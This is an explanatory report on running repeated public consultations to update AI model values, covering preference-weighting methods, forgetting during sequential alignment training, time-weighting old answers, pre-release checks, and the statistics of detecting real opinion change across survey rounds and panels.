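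In the next round, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer fits weights for each participant and adds that participant to the pool of jurors, leaving the components unchanged. If most of the newcomers resemble Ben, notes start to win. Freedman cites work by other researchers in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate one person's weights. However, the jury can only choose among the answers the language model drafts, so changing the jurors won't help if the model never drafts the answer the public would want.

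Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. She used six components from moral psychology (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) and set the weights for each century by hand. Sixteenth-century traditionalists, for instance, had average weights of −1.0 on equality and 1.2 on purity, while twenty-first-century progressives had 1.2 on equality and −0.6 on purity. Each simulated person made 20 choices between answers to questions such as whether the law should punish blasphemy. Freedman estimated each person's weights from these choices and used the estimates to rank answers to three new questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft.

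The estimated weights put pairs of answers in the same order as the true weights 91 per cent of the time for the sixteenth century, 86 per cent for the twentieth and 90 per cent for the twenty-first. So 20 comparisons are enough to recover a person's weights fairly well if the person judges answers by those six components, as the simulated people were designed to do. Freedman acknowledges that the winners chosen by a jury from a single century largely follow from the profiles she wrote.

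The six components measure moral concerns but not beliefs about facts. Under all four voting rules that Freedman compared, the simulated twentieth-century jury most often elected an answer in favour of the state trying witches. Few real people in 1950 would have agreed, mainly because they did not believe in witches. The winning answer rated highly on purity and authority, and half of that century's simulated population put positive weights on both. A jury drawn evenly from all three centuries elected the same answer.

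Fixed components have the same problem with values that emerge later. Suppose people start to care whether a chatbot labels its essays as AI-written, but the developer learned the components before anyone raised the issue. Two essays that differ only in the label would get the same scores on components such as "does what the user asked" and "shows both sides". Their totals would therefore be equal for every person, and refitting the weights could not change that. Participants may not be able to express the new concern either, because the questions in later rounds come from the original set.

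The error can also distort other weights. If the labelled essays also happen to be the balanced ones, people who want labels will keep choosing balanced essays, and the fitting procedure will raise their weight on showing both sides. The system will then add opposing arguments for people who only wanted a label. Fixing this requires learning the components again from new questions, the expensive step the method is meant to avoid. A developer could check when this is necessary by adding some newly written comparisons to each round and measuring how well the fitted weights predict people's choices.

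### What earlier rounds leave behind

An operator who uses Freedman's method can remove old views by dropping old jurors. Freedman proposes keeping only jurors recruited within a recent window of rounds, and derives a bound on the resulting error. Old views are harder to remove if a developer retrains the model itself, especially if each round starts from the previous round's model.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained a model on one set of preferences, then on another, and measured how much of the first set survived. They used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the one people preferred. Their score is the share of test pairs on which the model leans toward the preferred answer more than it did before any of this training, so 50 per cent means no change. Training for helpfulness raised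 the helpfulness score to 66.1 per cent. Training for harmlessness afterwards cut it to 55.4 per cent, removing two-thirds of the gain. When they reversed the order, harmlessness lost only a third of its gain. With a different dataset that had much stronger safety preferences, harmlessness lost nothing.

A round about privacy could therefore weaken what an earlier round taught the model about political essays, even if no participant had changed their mind about essays. Checking the two sets of answers for contradictions might not reveal this risk. Bhandari and colleagues found that the later training pushed the model in a direction almost unrelated to the earlier objective, rather than directly against it.

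A model may also retain values that the public has abandoned. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on a task and then reversed the training until their behaviour scores returned to where they had started. It reports that these models still gave the earlier training data a higher probability than the original models did. The difference was generally larger in models that had received more of the earlier training, and those models also relearned the old behaviour faster. A model could therefore pass every test of the public's new values and still pick up the old ones more easily than a model that had never learned them.

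Pretraining, the initial training on enormous quantities of text, may limit how much later rounds can change a model's values. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises a 2024 theory by Ji and colleagues that later disturbances tend to pull a model back toward its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data than alignment did. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that changing the prompt is enough to shift most of the values it measures, but that attachment to power and tradition is deeply rooted in some versions of Llama and Qwen, two families of open models. According to the paper, changing the most resistant values would require a new phase of full-scale pretraining. If the public's views on tradition changed, an ordinary round of retraining might not be enough to update those models.

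Starting every round from the same original model would remove the effects of earlier rounds, though not those of pretraining. It costs more because the developer has to repeat all the later training, but companies that regularly replace their models already do much of that work.

The alternative is to update the existing model while deliberately preserving some of its earlier behaviour. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) sets out the general form, in which the developer takes the loss for current preferences and adds a penalty, multiplied by a number λ, for departing from previously approved behaviour. Engineers would normally choose λ to keep the model stable. In a public scheme, λ also determines how much past participants' answers limit the influence of present participants, so the organisers should publish it and be prepared to defend it.

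None of these experiments took a model through several rounds in which people answered the same questions differently. *LifeAlign* (2025) comes closest in form. Its benchmark trains a model on six datasets in succession, but the datasets cover different subjects, such as following instructions, avoiding harm and telling the truth. It therefore tests whether a model can learn new things without losing what it learned earlier. After a repeated consultation, a model will sometimes have to unlearn part of what it learned earlier while keeping the rest.

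Value training can also weaken abilities unrelated to values. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained on facts about new people lost much of what they knew about earlier ones within the first few hundred training steps. Mixing in some of the old data partly prevented this. Value training introduces fewer new facts, so it may do less damage. *Thomson* (2026) reports essentially no loss across 18 benchmarks after its developers realigned open models to a document called the Public AI Constitution, but these were the developers' own tests. Narrow changes can still have wide effects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training models to refuse less on one topic disturbed their behaviour on unrelated ones, and extra training data from the affected areas largely repaired it.

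### Giving recent answers more weight

After several rounds, the developer has old answers as well as new ones. Discarding the old ones wastes data, and treating them all alike drags the model toward opinions that people no longer hold. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a compromise, in which each answer counts in training according to its age:

$$\text{weight}=\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

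T is the present, t is when the person answered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most recent answers have a weight of 1. If γ is 0.95, an answer loses half its weight in about 14 time steps.

Researchers tested time-weighting, which counts recent answers more than old ones, using real survey answers from different countries. They simulated American opinion gradually turning into Brazilian, Japanese or German opinion over 100 time steps, and the model had to predict the final preferences on questions it had not seen. With time-weighting it was right more than 60 per cent of the time, a modest gain over the roughly 55 per cent it reached when old and new answers counted equally. In other tests, where preferences changed suddenly and late, the gap reached 20 percentage points. When preferences did not change at all, time-weighting did no measurable harm.

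In a simpler artificial test, Son and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which drops old answers. It eventually did about as well but needed more training steps. Adding dates to the questions, in the hope that the model would infer the trend, barely helped.

These results carry over only partly to public consultation. The experiments had 100 time steps, while a scheme that runs every two years will have three or four rounds. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues also set γ using knowledge of when preferences changed, which an organiser would not have in advance.

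The choice of γ, the weight given to first-round answers relative to new ones, can decide the outcome. Suppose that 58 per cent wanted the plain essay in the first round and 47 per cent in the second, with equal numbers of participants. If first-round answers count half as much, the combined target is 50.7 per cent, so the plain essay keeps a narrow majority even though most second-round participants did not want it. The second-round majority prevails only if γ is less than three-eighths. An engineer who picks 0.5 because it is a round number would therefore override that majority. The organisers should settle γ before they see the results.

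### Checks before release

The pass marks should also be fixed in advance. A team that has spent months on a new model will find reasons to accept a near miss, and outsiders may suspect that it accepted only the near misses it liked.

If the target is a percentage, the developer should compare the model's shares with the public's, not just check that both favour the same side. It should ask the model every question twice, swapping the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given a choice between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and always chose the car at $1,000, so the repeated "A" appears to have indicated indifference. Asking in only one order would have made this look like a firm preference. The test should also include outcomes that never appeared in training.

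Ordinary requests matter more than questionnaires for testing the changed model. Each clause changed in the round needs many more than three test conversations. Even with 100 conversations, a compliance rate of 87% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The conversations should include awkward variations, such as the same essay request in another language or a user who argues with the note. An automated grader can mark them if people check the grader. Guo and Wolfe wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and reviewed every case where the grader disagreed with the label.

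Then the developer has to look for damage elsewhere. It should put the questions from earlier rounds to the new model and examine the answers individually, because Bhandari and colleagues found that a stable average can hide gains on some pairs and losses on others. For general abilities, *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as

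$$F=C(\text{old})-C(\text{new})$$

where C is the average score on a set of benchmarks unrelated to the alignment training. A positive F means that the model has got worse. The average can mislead here as well. With 18 benchmarks, an 18-point collapse in one of them lowers C by a single point, so each benchmark needs its own limit.

The developer will usually have several candidate versions by this stage, and should choose between them using measures that did not guide training. *Thomson* searched for promising versions with quick approximate measures, then picked the final ones using separate tests of values, general ability and willingness to refuse unsafe requests.

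Before the new model is released, some of the people who took part in the round should compare it with the old one. They could read a few dozen of the new model's answers next to the old model's, without knowing which is which, and choose the ones that better reflect what they asked for. Of the checks here, only this one can catch cases where the public's answers were translated badly into training goals and the model then learned those goals correctly. If the new model fails, the old one stays in use even though the public has just revised its values, so the developer should publish the reason and a date for the next attempt.

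## Telling a real change in public values from noise

In the running example, support for the plain one-sided essay falls from 58 per cent in one round to 47 per cent in the next. The public's values may have changed. It may also be that the organisers happened to recruit more people who like to see both sides, that many participants had no firm view and would have answered differently a week later, or that someone reworded the question or the briefing. Unless the developer can tell these explanations apart, it may retrain the model to reflect a change in values that never happened.

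### Chance in the draw

Two random samples from the same population rarely give the same percentage. Organisers can calculate how large a gap to expect from chance alone. This is the standard error of the difference:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two rounds, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who answered. Suppose support moves from 52 to 56 per cent in two independent samples of 1,000. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the four-point rise is about 1.8 standard errors (z = 1.8), below the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call a change significant. When nothing has changed, chance produces a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors in only 5 per cent of comparisons.

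Opinion may still have moved. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 8.4. If support had risen by four points, two samples of this size would produce a significant result only about 43 per cent of the time. An organiser who reads every non-significant result as "no change" will miss many real changes.

How small a change a consultation can detect depends mostly on its size. For opinions that are fairly evenly split:

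| People in each round | Smallest significant gap | Real change it would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

With 2,000 people in each round, the fall from 58 to 47 per cent is about seven standard errors, so sampling error can't explain it. A citizens' assembly of 100 is poorly suited to detecting such changes. Even the 14 points in the table is optimistic, because assembly members persuade one another, and 100 people who have talked for several weekends provide less information than 100 who answered separately.

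Surveys are also less precise than the formula suggests if pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two American surveys, gives a design effect of 1.67 for the later one, so its 1,320 respondents provide about as much precision as 790 people from a simple random sample. With the same design effect, z in the worked example would fall from 1.8 to 1.4.

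A consultation usually asks many questions, and some will appear to show a change by chance. If the organisers repeat 100 questions and opinion has not moved on any of them, about five will still show a "significant" change at the 5 per cent level, and those five would probably get the most attention. The organisers could demand stronger evidence, but to keep the risk of even one false change down to 5 per cent, they would need a z of about 3.5 on each question. With 1,000 people a round, that is a gap of nearly eight points, and most real changes would be too small to pass. It would be better to name in advance the few questions that could lead to retraining, and to check any surprise on the other questions in the next round.

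### People who change their answers within days

The same person can give different answers to the same question, even when nothing important has happened in between. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, measured how often this happens with a moral choice. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They gave participants eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

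Each session had 60 of these comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, among many that were new to participants. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients so that participants would not recognise the repeats. Two of the six were fairly easy because seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. In two others, four facts favoured each patient.

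Participants could complete up to five sessions, and those who completed all five took a little over eight days on average. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. They are probably more conscientious than average, so answers to a typical survey might be less stable than theirs.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the choice was difficult, when they took longer over it, and when they weighed more of the facts. This fits Kanwal and Tran's view that people often work out a preference on the spot. Cleaning the data by removing inconsistent participants is therefore risky, because it would tend to remove the people who gave the choices the most thought.

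Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then used it to predict that person's choices in 10,000 new comparisons. The more time had passed between two sessions, the less the two models' predictions matched, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty answers are not many for estimating the importance of eight facts, so some disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed, but that would not explain why the disagreement grew with time.

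The researchers divided participants at the midpoint on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to those answers. Among the 153 who were unstable on both, the importance of the different facts kept shifting. Among the 147 who were relatively stable on both, many came to rely more heavily on the fact they considered most important. They might have been learning what they really thought, or getting tired. A developer would want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore fatigue, but a record of choices looks the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

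Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate AI model on each person's choices, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one. A single language model trained on everyone's choices reduced the difference to 5 points but made more errors for every group. For the doubly unstable participants, the individual models also tended to become less accurate as more questions passed after training. This is a concern for methods such as Freedman's, which rely on a few comparisons from each person.

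If people's answers are unstable but vary independently of one another, the standard error already allows for the resulting variation between rounds, because it treats each answer as a single draw whether or not the person would repeat it. But unstable answers make a real change look smaller. Suppose people give the opposite of their usual answer 15 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent usually favour the plain essay, only 64 per cent will choose it in the survey. If that 70 per cent later drops to 50, the survey will show a fall of 14 points instead of 20.

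The risk of a false alarm comes from temporary shifts in opinion that many people share. If a chatbot caused a political scandal the week before a round, thousands of people might turn against one-sided essays and then gradually return to their earlier view. Standard errors don't account for this kind of shift. A later round would show that it was temporary, and averaging several rounds would reduce its effect.

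A study lasting days provides little evidence about drift over years, but it can measure the background level of noise, which is how much people contradict themselves when their values have had almost no time to change. If 15 per cent of participants gave a different answer two years later, that might be no more than would have done so within a few days.

### How quickly attitudes toward AI move

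The Annenberg surveys cover a longer gap. The researchers questioned 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the comparison is more precise than one between separate samples. Opposition to building new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 48.9 to 60.6 per cent. Allowing for the margin of error, the rise was between 6.9 and 16.6 points, so it was almost certainly more than chance. The growth was in strong opposition, which went from 31 to 44 per cent.

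Other opinions hardly moved. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4 to 67.9 per cent, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 41.9 to 39.5 per cent. Neither change was significant. Many people had still changed their answers, but in directions that largely cancelled out. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

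The share of people who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22 to 16 per cent, even though other sources show businesses adopting it more widely. The summer holidays might explain the fall, which was steepest among people under 30, from 25 to 14 per cent. But reported daily use also fell from 17 to 11 per cent among people over 65, few of whom are likely to be students. Whatever the cause, the fall is a good reason to hold every round at the same time of year.

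The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, reproduces results from an annual multi-country survey by the polling company Ipsos. The share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, and the share who say these products make them nervous rose from 50 to 52 per cent. Expectations about work barely changed, with 11 per cent in both years thinking it very likely that AI would replace their job within five years.

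The 2025 survey had 23,216 respondents in 30 countries. If the previous year's sample was about as large, a four-point rise is far too big to be sampling error. But the list of participating countries has changed over the years, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. If the organisers replaced three of 30 countries at 40 per cent with three at 80 per cent, the average across countries would rise by four points without anyone changing their mind. Comparing each country with itself avoids this problem, so the increases in optimism in Germany (12 points between 2022 and 2025) and France (10 points) are more convincing than the global figure.

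Rounding can also affect the reported size of a small change. Stanford HAI gives the rise in nervousness between 2024 and 2025 as two points in one place and three in another. Rounding could explain both figures. For example, a rise from 49.6 to 52.4 per cent is 2.8 points, which rounds to three, but the rounded percentages, 50 and 52, are two points apart. A developer should calculate changes from the unrounded figures.

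None of these questions is about what a model should value. Someone can become more nervous about AI, or start campaigning against a nearby data center, without changing their view on whether a chatbot should write a one-sided essay. Growing distrust might lead people to want models that ask permission more often, but it might equally lead them to use AI less without wanting it to behave differently. Attitude surveys can help the organisers choose questions, but they would have to ask about the behaviour directly to learn what to train models toward.

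### How quickly people's values move

Sociologists have studied change in broader values by asking the same adults the same questions several times. They disagree about whether adults keep revising their views in response to events, or mostly settle them when young and then fluctuate around a fixed point. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, call the first view active updating and the second settled dispositions. They compared the two using 183 measures from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Between 2006 and 2014, it interviewed groups of people three times each, about two years apart.

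Their test predicts a person's third answer from the first two:

$$E(y_3)=\alpha+\beta\,[\varphi y_2+(1-\varphi)y_1]$$

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the person's three answers, α is a constant, and β shows how well the first two answers predict the third. The important quantity is φ, the weight on the second answer. If people fluctuate around a settled view, the first two answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. If they change their minds and stick with the change, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ moves toward 1.

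In three interviews, 2,259 people answered whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all of those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half, or 129 people, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, under 1 per cent of the sample, who show signs of a lasting change.

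About 40 per cent of the measures showed no lasting change, and on most measures fewer than 1 per cent of people seemed to make a lasting change in two years. Gay rights was a striking exception. Many adults revised their views on it at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions and the subject was constantly in the news.

The method cannot detect a change in which everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant α absorbs the movement and leaves φ unaffected. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly address this with a different technique that can also test for shifts in the average. They analysed each question separately in each of the three panels. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of these cases and active updating in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive.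 A model that allowed neither individual updating nor any shift in the average over four years fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably.

In the main reply, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch argues that four years is too short to detect lasting change. Lersch examined 428 measures from long-running panels in five countries, some of which followed people for decades, and found strong support for lasting change in adulthood. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the two sides' numbers differ less than their conclusions. The evidence in Lersch's analysis favoured lasting change on 297 of the 428 measures, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

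Suppose opinion is evenly split and everyone moves 0.07 standard deviations in the same direction over a decade. Support would rise from 50 to just under 53 per cent, a change that two surveys of 1,000 people would usually miss. The real shift in overall support would normally be smaller, because people do not all move the same way.

Edelmann and colleagues combined evidence on 609 measures and found that lasting change within individuals typically accounted for between 3 and 8 per cent of the total variation in answers. Between 22 and 37 per cent was short-term fluctuation or measurement error, and most of the rest was stable difference between people. So when the same person gives two different answers a few years apart, the safest first guess is that the difference won't last. The rise in opposition to data centers has not yet been tested this way, because it takes at least three interviews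 with the same people to see whether they return to their old position.

Generational replacement can still change a population's values a great deal while most adults keep the same views. Kiley and Vaisey note that over 40 per cent of American adults supported a ban on interracial marriage in 1972, and that thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Support fell by roughly a percentage point a year. They also suggest that opinion on legalising marijuana changed mostly through new generations, whereas many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage.

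Views on how chatbots should behave may move faster than views on abortion or gender roles. The subject is more like gay rights in the years of that study, because it is in the news and political leaders are still working out their positions. Many people are also forming an opinion for the first time. Chatbots keep changing too, so an identical question can refer to a different thing in each round.

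A lasting change in survey answers may not reflect a change in values. In the General Social Survey, the question about confidence in the executive branch showed the strongest sign of lasting change of any measure, but the change was concentrated in the 2008 to 2012 panel, in which a new president took office between the first two interviews. For that panel φ was 0.95, compared with 0.57 for the panel interviewed entirely under President Obama. People were judging a new administration, quite possibly by their old standards. Similarly, someone who stops approving of one-sided essays because chatbots have become more persuasive may have kept the same values. The developer may still need to change the model's behaviour because of that added persuasiveness, but it would be wrong to report that the public had become less tolerant of partisan argument.

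### Making rounds comparable

Organisers can prevent much of this confusion when they design the questionnaire. A core set of questions should stay identical in every round, including the answer options and the questions that come just before them. People should also judge the same thing each time. For example, organisers could show participants the same two essays and the same description of what the chatbot can do, rather than asking only about "a chatbot". A separate question could ask about the chatbots of the day. If only the answers to that question change, the technology has probably changed more than people's values have.

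Some questions should also appear twice within the same round, well apart and with the options reversed, as in the kidney study. Suppose 18 per cent of participants contradict themselves. This is what would happen if everyone gave the opposite of their usual answer about one time in ten, since the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

$$2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$$

Slips at that rate shrink every real change by a fifth, so an observed fall of 8 points would correspond to a fall of about 10 in people's usual views. If the organisers question the same people again in the next round, the share who contradict themselves within an hour also serves as a baseline. When that share is 18 per cent and 19 per cent contradict themselves after two years, there is little sign that individuals have changed. Slips alone would not explain a two-year figure of 30 per cent, though the change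 may still be temporary. Participants who remember their first answer will make the baseline look too low, so it helps to hide the repeated questions among many others.

The organisers will eventually have to reword a core question because the old wording has become confusing or refers to something that no longer exists. When they do, they should give the old wording to a random half of the sample and the new wording to the other half. Suppose 58 per cent supported the plain essay in the previous round. In the new round, 57 per cent support it under the old wording and 47 per cent under the new. Opinion has barely changed, and nearly all of the apparent drop comes from the rewording. If the organisers had used only the new wording, they would have reported an 11-point drop in support, and the developer might have retrained the model to match.

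With 1,000 people in each half of the comparison, the estimated ten-point effect of the wording could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 14 points, so the organisers should not subtract ten from every earlier result as if that figure were exact. The effect may also change over time, for example if a word that sounds neutral now becomes a political slogan. Running both versions for two rounds would show whether the gap is stable.

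Briefing materials for deliberative polls and assemblies need the same care, because they can affect answers as much as question wording does. When organisers update a briefing, they could give the old version to some randomly chosen discussion groups. They should also compare the answers people give on arrival, before any briefing, with those from the previous round. If the arrival answers match but the final answers differ, the new briefing or the discussions probably caused the change.

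## Keeping the same participants or drawing new ones

Even when the questions and briefings stay the same, two rounds can give different results because different people answered. Organisers can reduce this problem by consulting the same people each time. But taking part in one round may change how people answer in the next, and some will drop out.

Organisers can draw a fresh sample for every round or use a fixed panel, in which the same people answer every time. A rotating panel is a compromise in which the organisers replace a set share of the participants each round. For example, groups A and B might answer in the first round, B and C in the second, and C and D in the third. Most people then take part twice, and half the people in each round also took part in the previous one.

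### How overlap sharpens the comparison

Suppose the first round happens to recruit too many people who like one-sided essays. If half of them return, the second sample will lean partly the same way, and subtracting one result from the other cancels some of the error. The UN Statistics Division's *Designing Household Survey Samples*, a handbook for government statisticians, has a formula for this effect. For two rounds of equal size and a fairly small change, it comes to

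$$\text{variance of the change}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}(1-P\rho)$$

n is the number of people in each round, and σ² is the variance of a single answer, which for a yes-or-no question is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no. P is the share of participants who answered in both rounds. ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, which is 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 if it predicts it perfectly. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

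With two fresh samples of 1,000, a rise from 52 to 56 per cent fell just short of significance. If half the participants answered both times and ρ is 0.7, the term in brackets is 0.65. The standard error falls from about 2.2 points to 1.8, and z rises from 1.8 to 2.2, making the change significant. To get the same precision from fresh samples, the organisers would need about 1,540 people in each round.

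The gain depends on both P and ρ. For the same four-point rise, z would be:

| Share who return | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Half | 1.95 | 2.07 | 2.23 |
| Two-thirds | 2.01 | 2.20 | 2.46 |
| All | 2.15 | 2.54 | 3.28 |

Unstable answers lower ρ. If people often contradict themselves, the returning half will not lean the same way as before, so there is less error to cancel. Suppose opinion is evenly split, nobody really changes their mind, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer a fraction e of the time. Then

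$$\rho=(1-2e)^2$$

In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time. A rate of 6 per cent would give a ρ of 0.77, but 20 per cent would give only 0.36, and keeping half the participants would then raise z from 1.8 to just under 2.0. A panel therefore helps least on the questions people find hardest.

A ρ of 0.7 is probably optimistic for questions about values. In *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, Cantwell considers 0.8 realistic for employment, but closer to 0.5 for unemployment and 0.2 or even 0 for some other characteristics. In the Annenberg surveys, the correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64 after only a few months, and it would probably be lower after two years.

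When only some participants return, organisers can measure change more precisely by giving extra weight to the people who answered twice. In Cantwell's example, with half the sample returning and a ρ of 0.8, the variance of the change is 60 per cent of what fresh samples would give. The extra weight cuts it to 33 per cent. However, the published change may then no longer equal the difference between the published results. The organisers might report 52 per cent in one round, 56 per cent in the next and a rise of five points. Statisticians can explain the mismatch, but in a consultation meant to earn public trust it would look like a mistake or a trick.

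Overlap is a disadvantage when the aim is to combine rounds instead of comparing them. Averaging two rounds makes the estimate more precise, but less so when the same people answer twice, because they add less new information than newcomers would. If everyone returns and ρ is 0.7, the standard error of the average is 30 per cent larger than it would be with two fresh samples. A developer who pools old and new answers, as in the time-weighting method of Son and colleagues, should therefore prefer new participants.

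### What returning participants cost

*Attrition* is the loss of panel members between rounds. In the Annenberg surveys, 93 per cent of the people in the first round answered again a few months later. In the kidney study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, although the sessions were at most three days apart. Each session involved sixty difficult comparisons, so the workload probably affected attrition more than the length of the gap did.

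The UN Statistics Division warns that estimates become highly questionable once more than 10 to 15 per cent of a sample fails to respond. A panel that lost 7 per cent of its remaining members between rounds would exceed that limit by the fourth round, when nearly 20 per cent would be gone. That figure excludes people who declined to join.

Dropouts distort a panel's results most when one side leaves at a higher rate than the other. Suppose 580 people in a panel of 1,000 favour the plain essay and 420 prefer the added note. If a tenth of the first group and three-tenths of the second drop out, support for the plain essay will rise from 58 to 64 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind. The organisers can detect this by checking how the remaining members answered in the first round. If 64 per cent of them favoured the plain essay then too, the rise came from the departures. But the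 organisers still wouldn't know whether the people who left had since changed their views.

People who stay may answer differently because they have answered before, which researchers call panel conditioning. The American labour-force survey interviews each household eight times over 16 months. According to the UN Statistics Division, the unemployment estimate from first interviews is consistently about 7 per cent higher than the average across all eight. If the average were 5 per cent, the first-interview estimate would be about 5.35 per cent. Some people may learn which answers lead to extra questions and avoid those answers. Others may get bored, or change their behaviour because of the survey.

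Taking part in a consultation on AI could change people's later answers by making them curious about the topic. Someone who has spent 15 minutes thinking about one-sided essays may notice them afterwards, read about them and form a firmer opinion. Their second answer might be more thoughtful than the first but less typical of the public.

A rotating panel limits this effect but still distorts the comparison between the first two rounds. Everyone is new in the first round, but half the participants in the second have answered before. If experience makes people four points less likely to choose the plain essay, support will appear to fall by two points in the second round even if opinion hasn't changed. From then on, the mix of newcomers and returning members stays the same, so a constant effect cancels out of later comparisons. The organisers can check the second round by comparing its newcomers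 with the whole first sample, although with only 500 newcomers they would miss small differences.

A more basic problem with a fixed panel is that its members grow older, while people who reach adulthood or immigrate after recruitment never get a chance to join. The panel therefore misses much of the change that comes from new generations replacing old ones, however carefully the organisers keep in touch with its members.

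For a survey that will run only twice, the UN Statistics Division recommends questioning the same households both times. For three or more rounds, it recommends a partial overlap and suggests replacing half the sample each time. In its example, an income survey covers 8,000 households in each of three years spread over a decade. Replacing 4,000 households in the second round and the other 4,000 original households in the third brings the total to 16,000, compared with 24,000 for three fresh samples.

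For public values, replacing a third of the panel each round would be better than replacing half. It takes at least three answers from the same person to judge whether a change of mind lasts, and members of a panel that replaces half each round give at most two. With a third replaced, everyone who joins after the panel is running answers in three successive rounds. Two-thirds of the participants also overlap from one round to the next, which raises z in the worked example to about 2.5 if ρ is 0.7. If the Collective Intelligence Project adopted this rule for the panels it promised for 2026 and kept to a round every other month, each person would serve for about four months. That would help it detect short-lived reactions to the news, but not changes over years.

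### Whether deliberation changes people for good

Returning participants pose a bigger problem in a deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly, where organisers inform people and let them persuade one another. By the end, participants no longer think like the public they came from. If those changes lasted, organisers could not use former participants to measure what the public thinks.

America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion in Dallas in September 2019, provides some evidence on how long the effects of deliberation last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed 523 registered voters who attended and discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaires without attending. On 26 of the 47 proposals in the questionnaires, Democrats and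 Republicans began far apart, with many at opposite extremes. Over the weekend the two parties moved significantly closer on 20 of these, and on some proposals opinion within a party shifted by 40 percentage points. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

Ten months later, much of the change in participants' views had faded. Their average position on the 26 proposals still differed a little from where it began, but the difference appeared to vanish once Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for changes in the control group. According to PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's educational site, participants' feelings toward people in the other party had also mostly returned to their original levels.

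But the participants still differed from the control group. In October 2020, they favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. They were also following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own political opinions worth listening to. Earlier that year, more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress.

Fishkin and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap in voting intentions. The two groups differed in age, education, party and other characteristics by about the same amount in each survey, so uneven attrition is unlikely to have caused the gap. Participants and controls with similar starting views also judged the government's handling of the pandemic similarly. The researchers conclude that the weekend made participants more politically engaged, which then affected how they voted.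 That is plausible, but a gap this large after one weekend needs a second study, especially since votes usually change less easily than policy opinions.

In a repeated consultation, former members can therefore look representative on the questions they discussed and still differ from the public in other ways. Matching the group to the population on age, sex and even policy views would not reveal the difference. The researchers last asked the policy questions at ten months, so the study does not show what remains after two years.

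Fishkin and colleagues argue that a consultation is not undermined when its effect on participants fades, because its purpose is to find out what a cross-section of the public thinks after weighing the arguments. Participants' memories fade and they go back to their usual friends and news sources, but the recommendation still stands as their considered judgement. Similarly, a law passed by a parliament remains in force after people have forgotten the debate.

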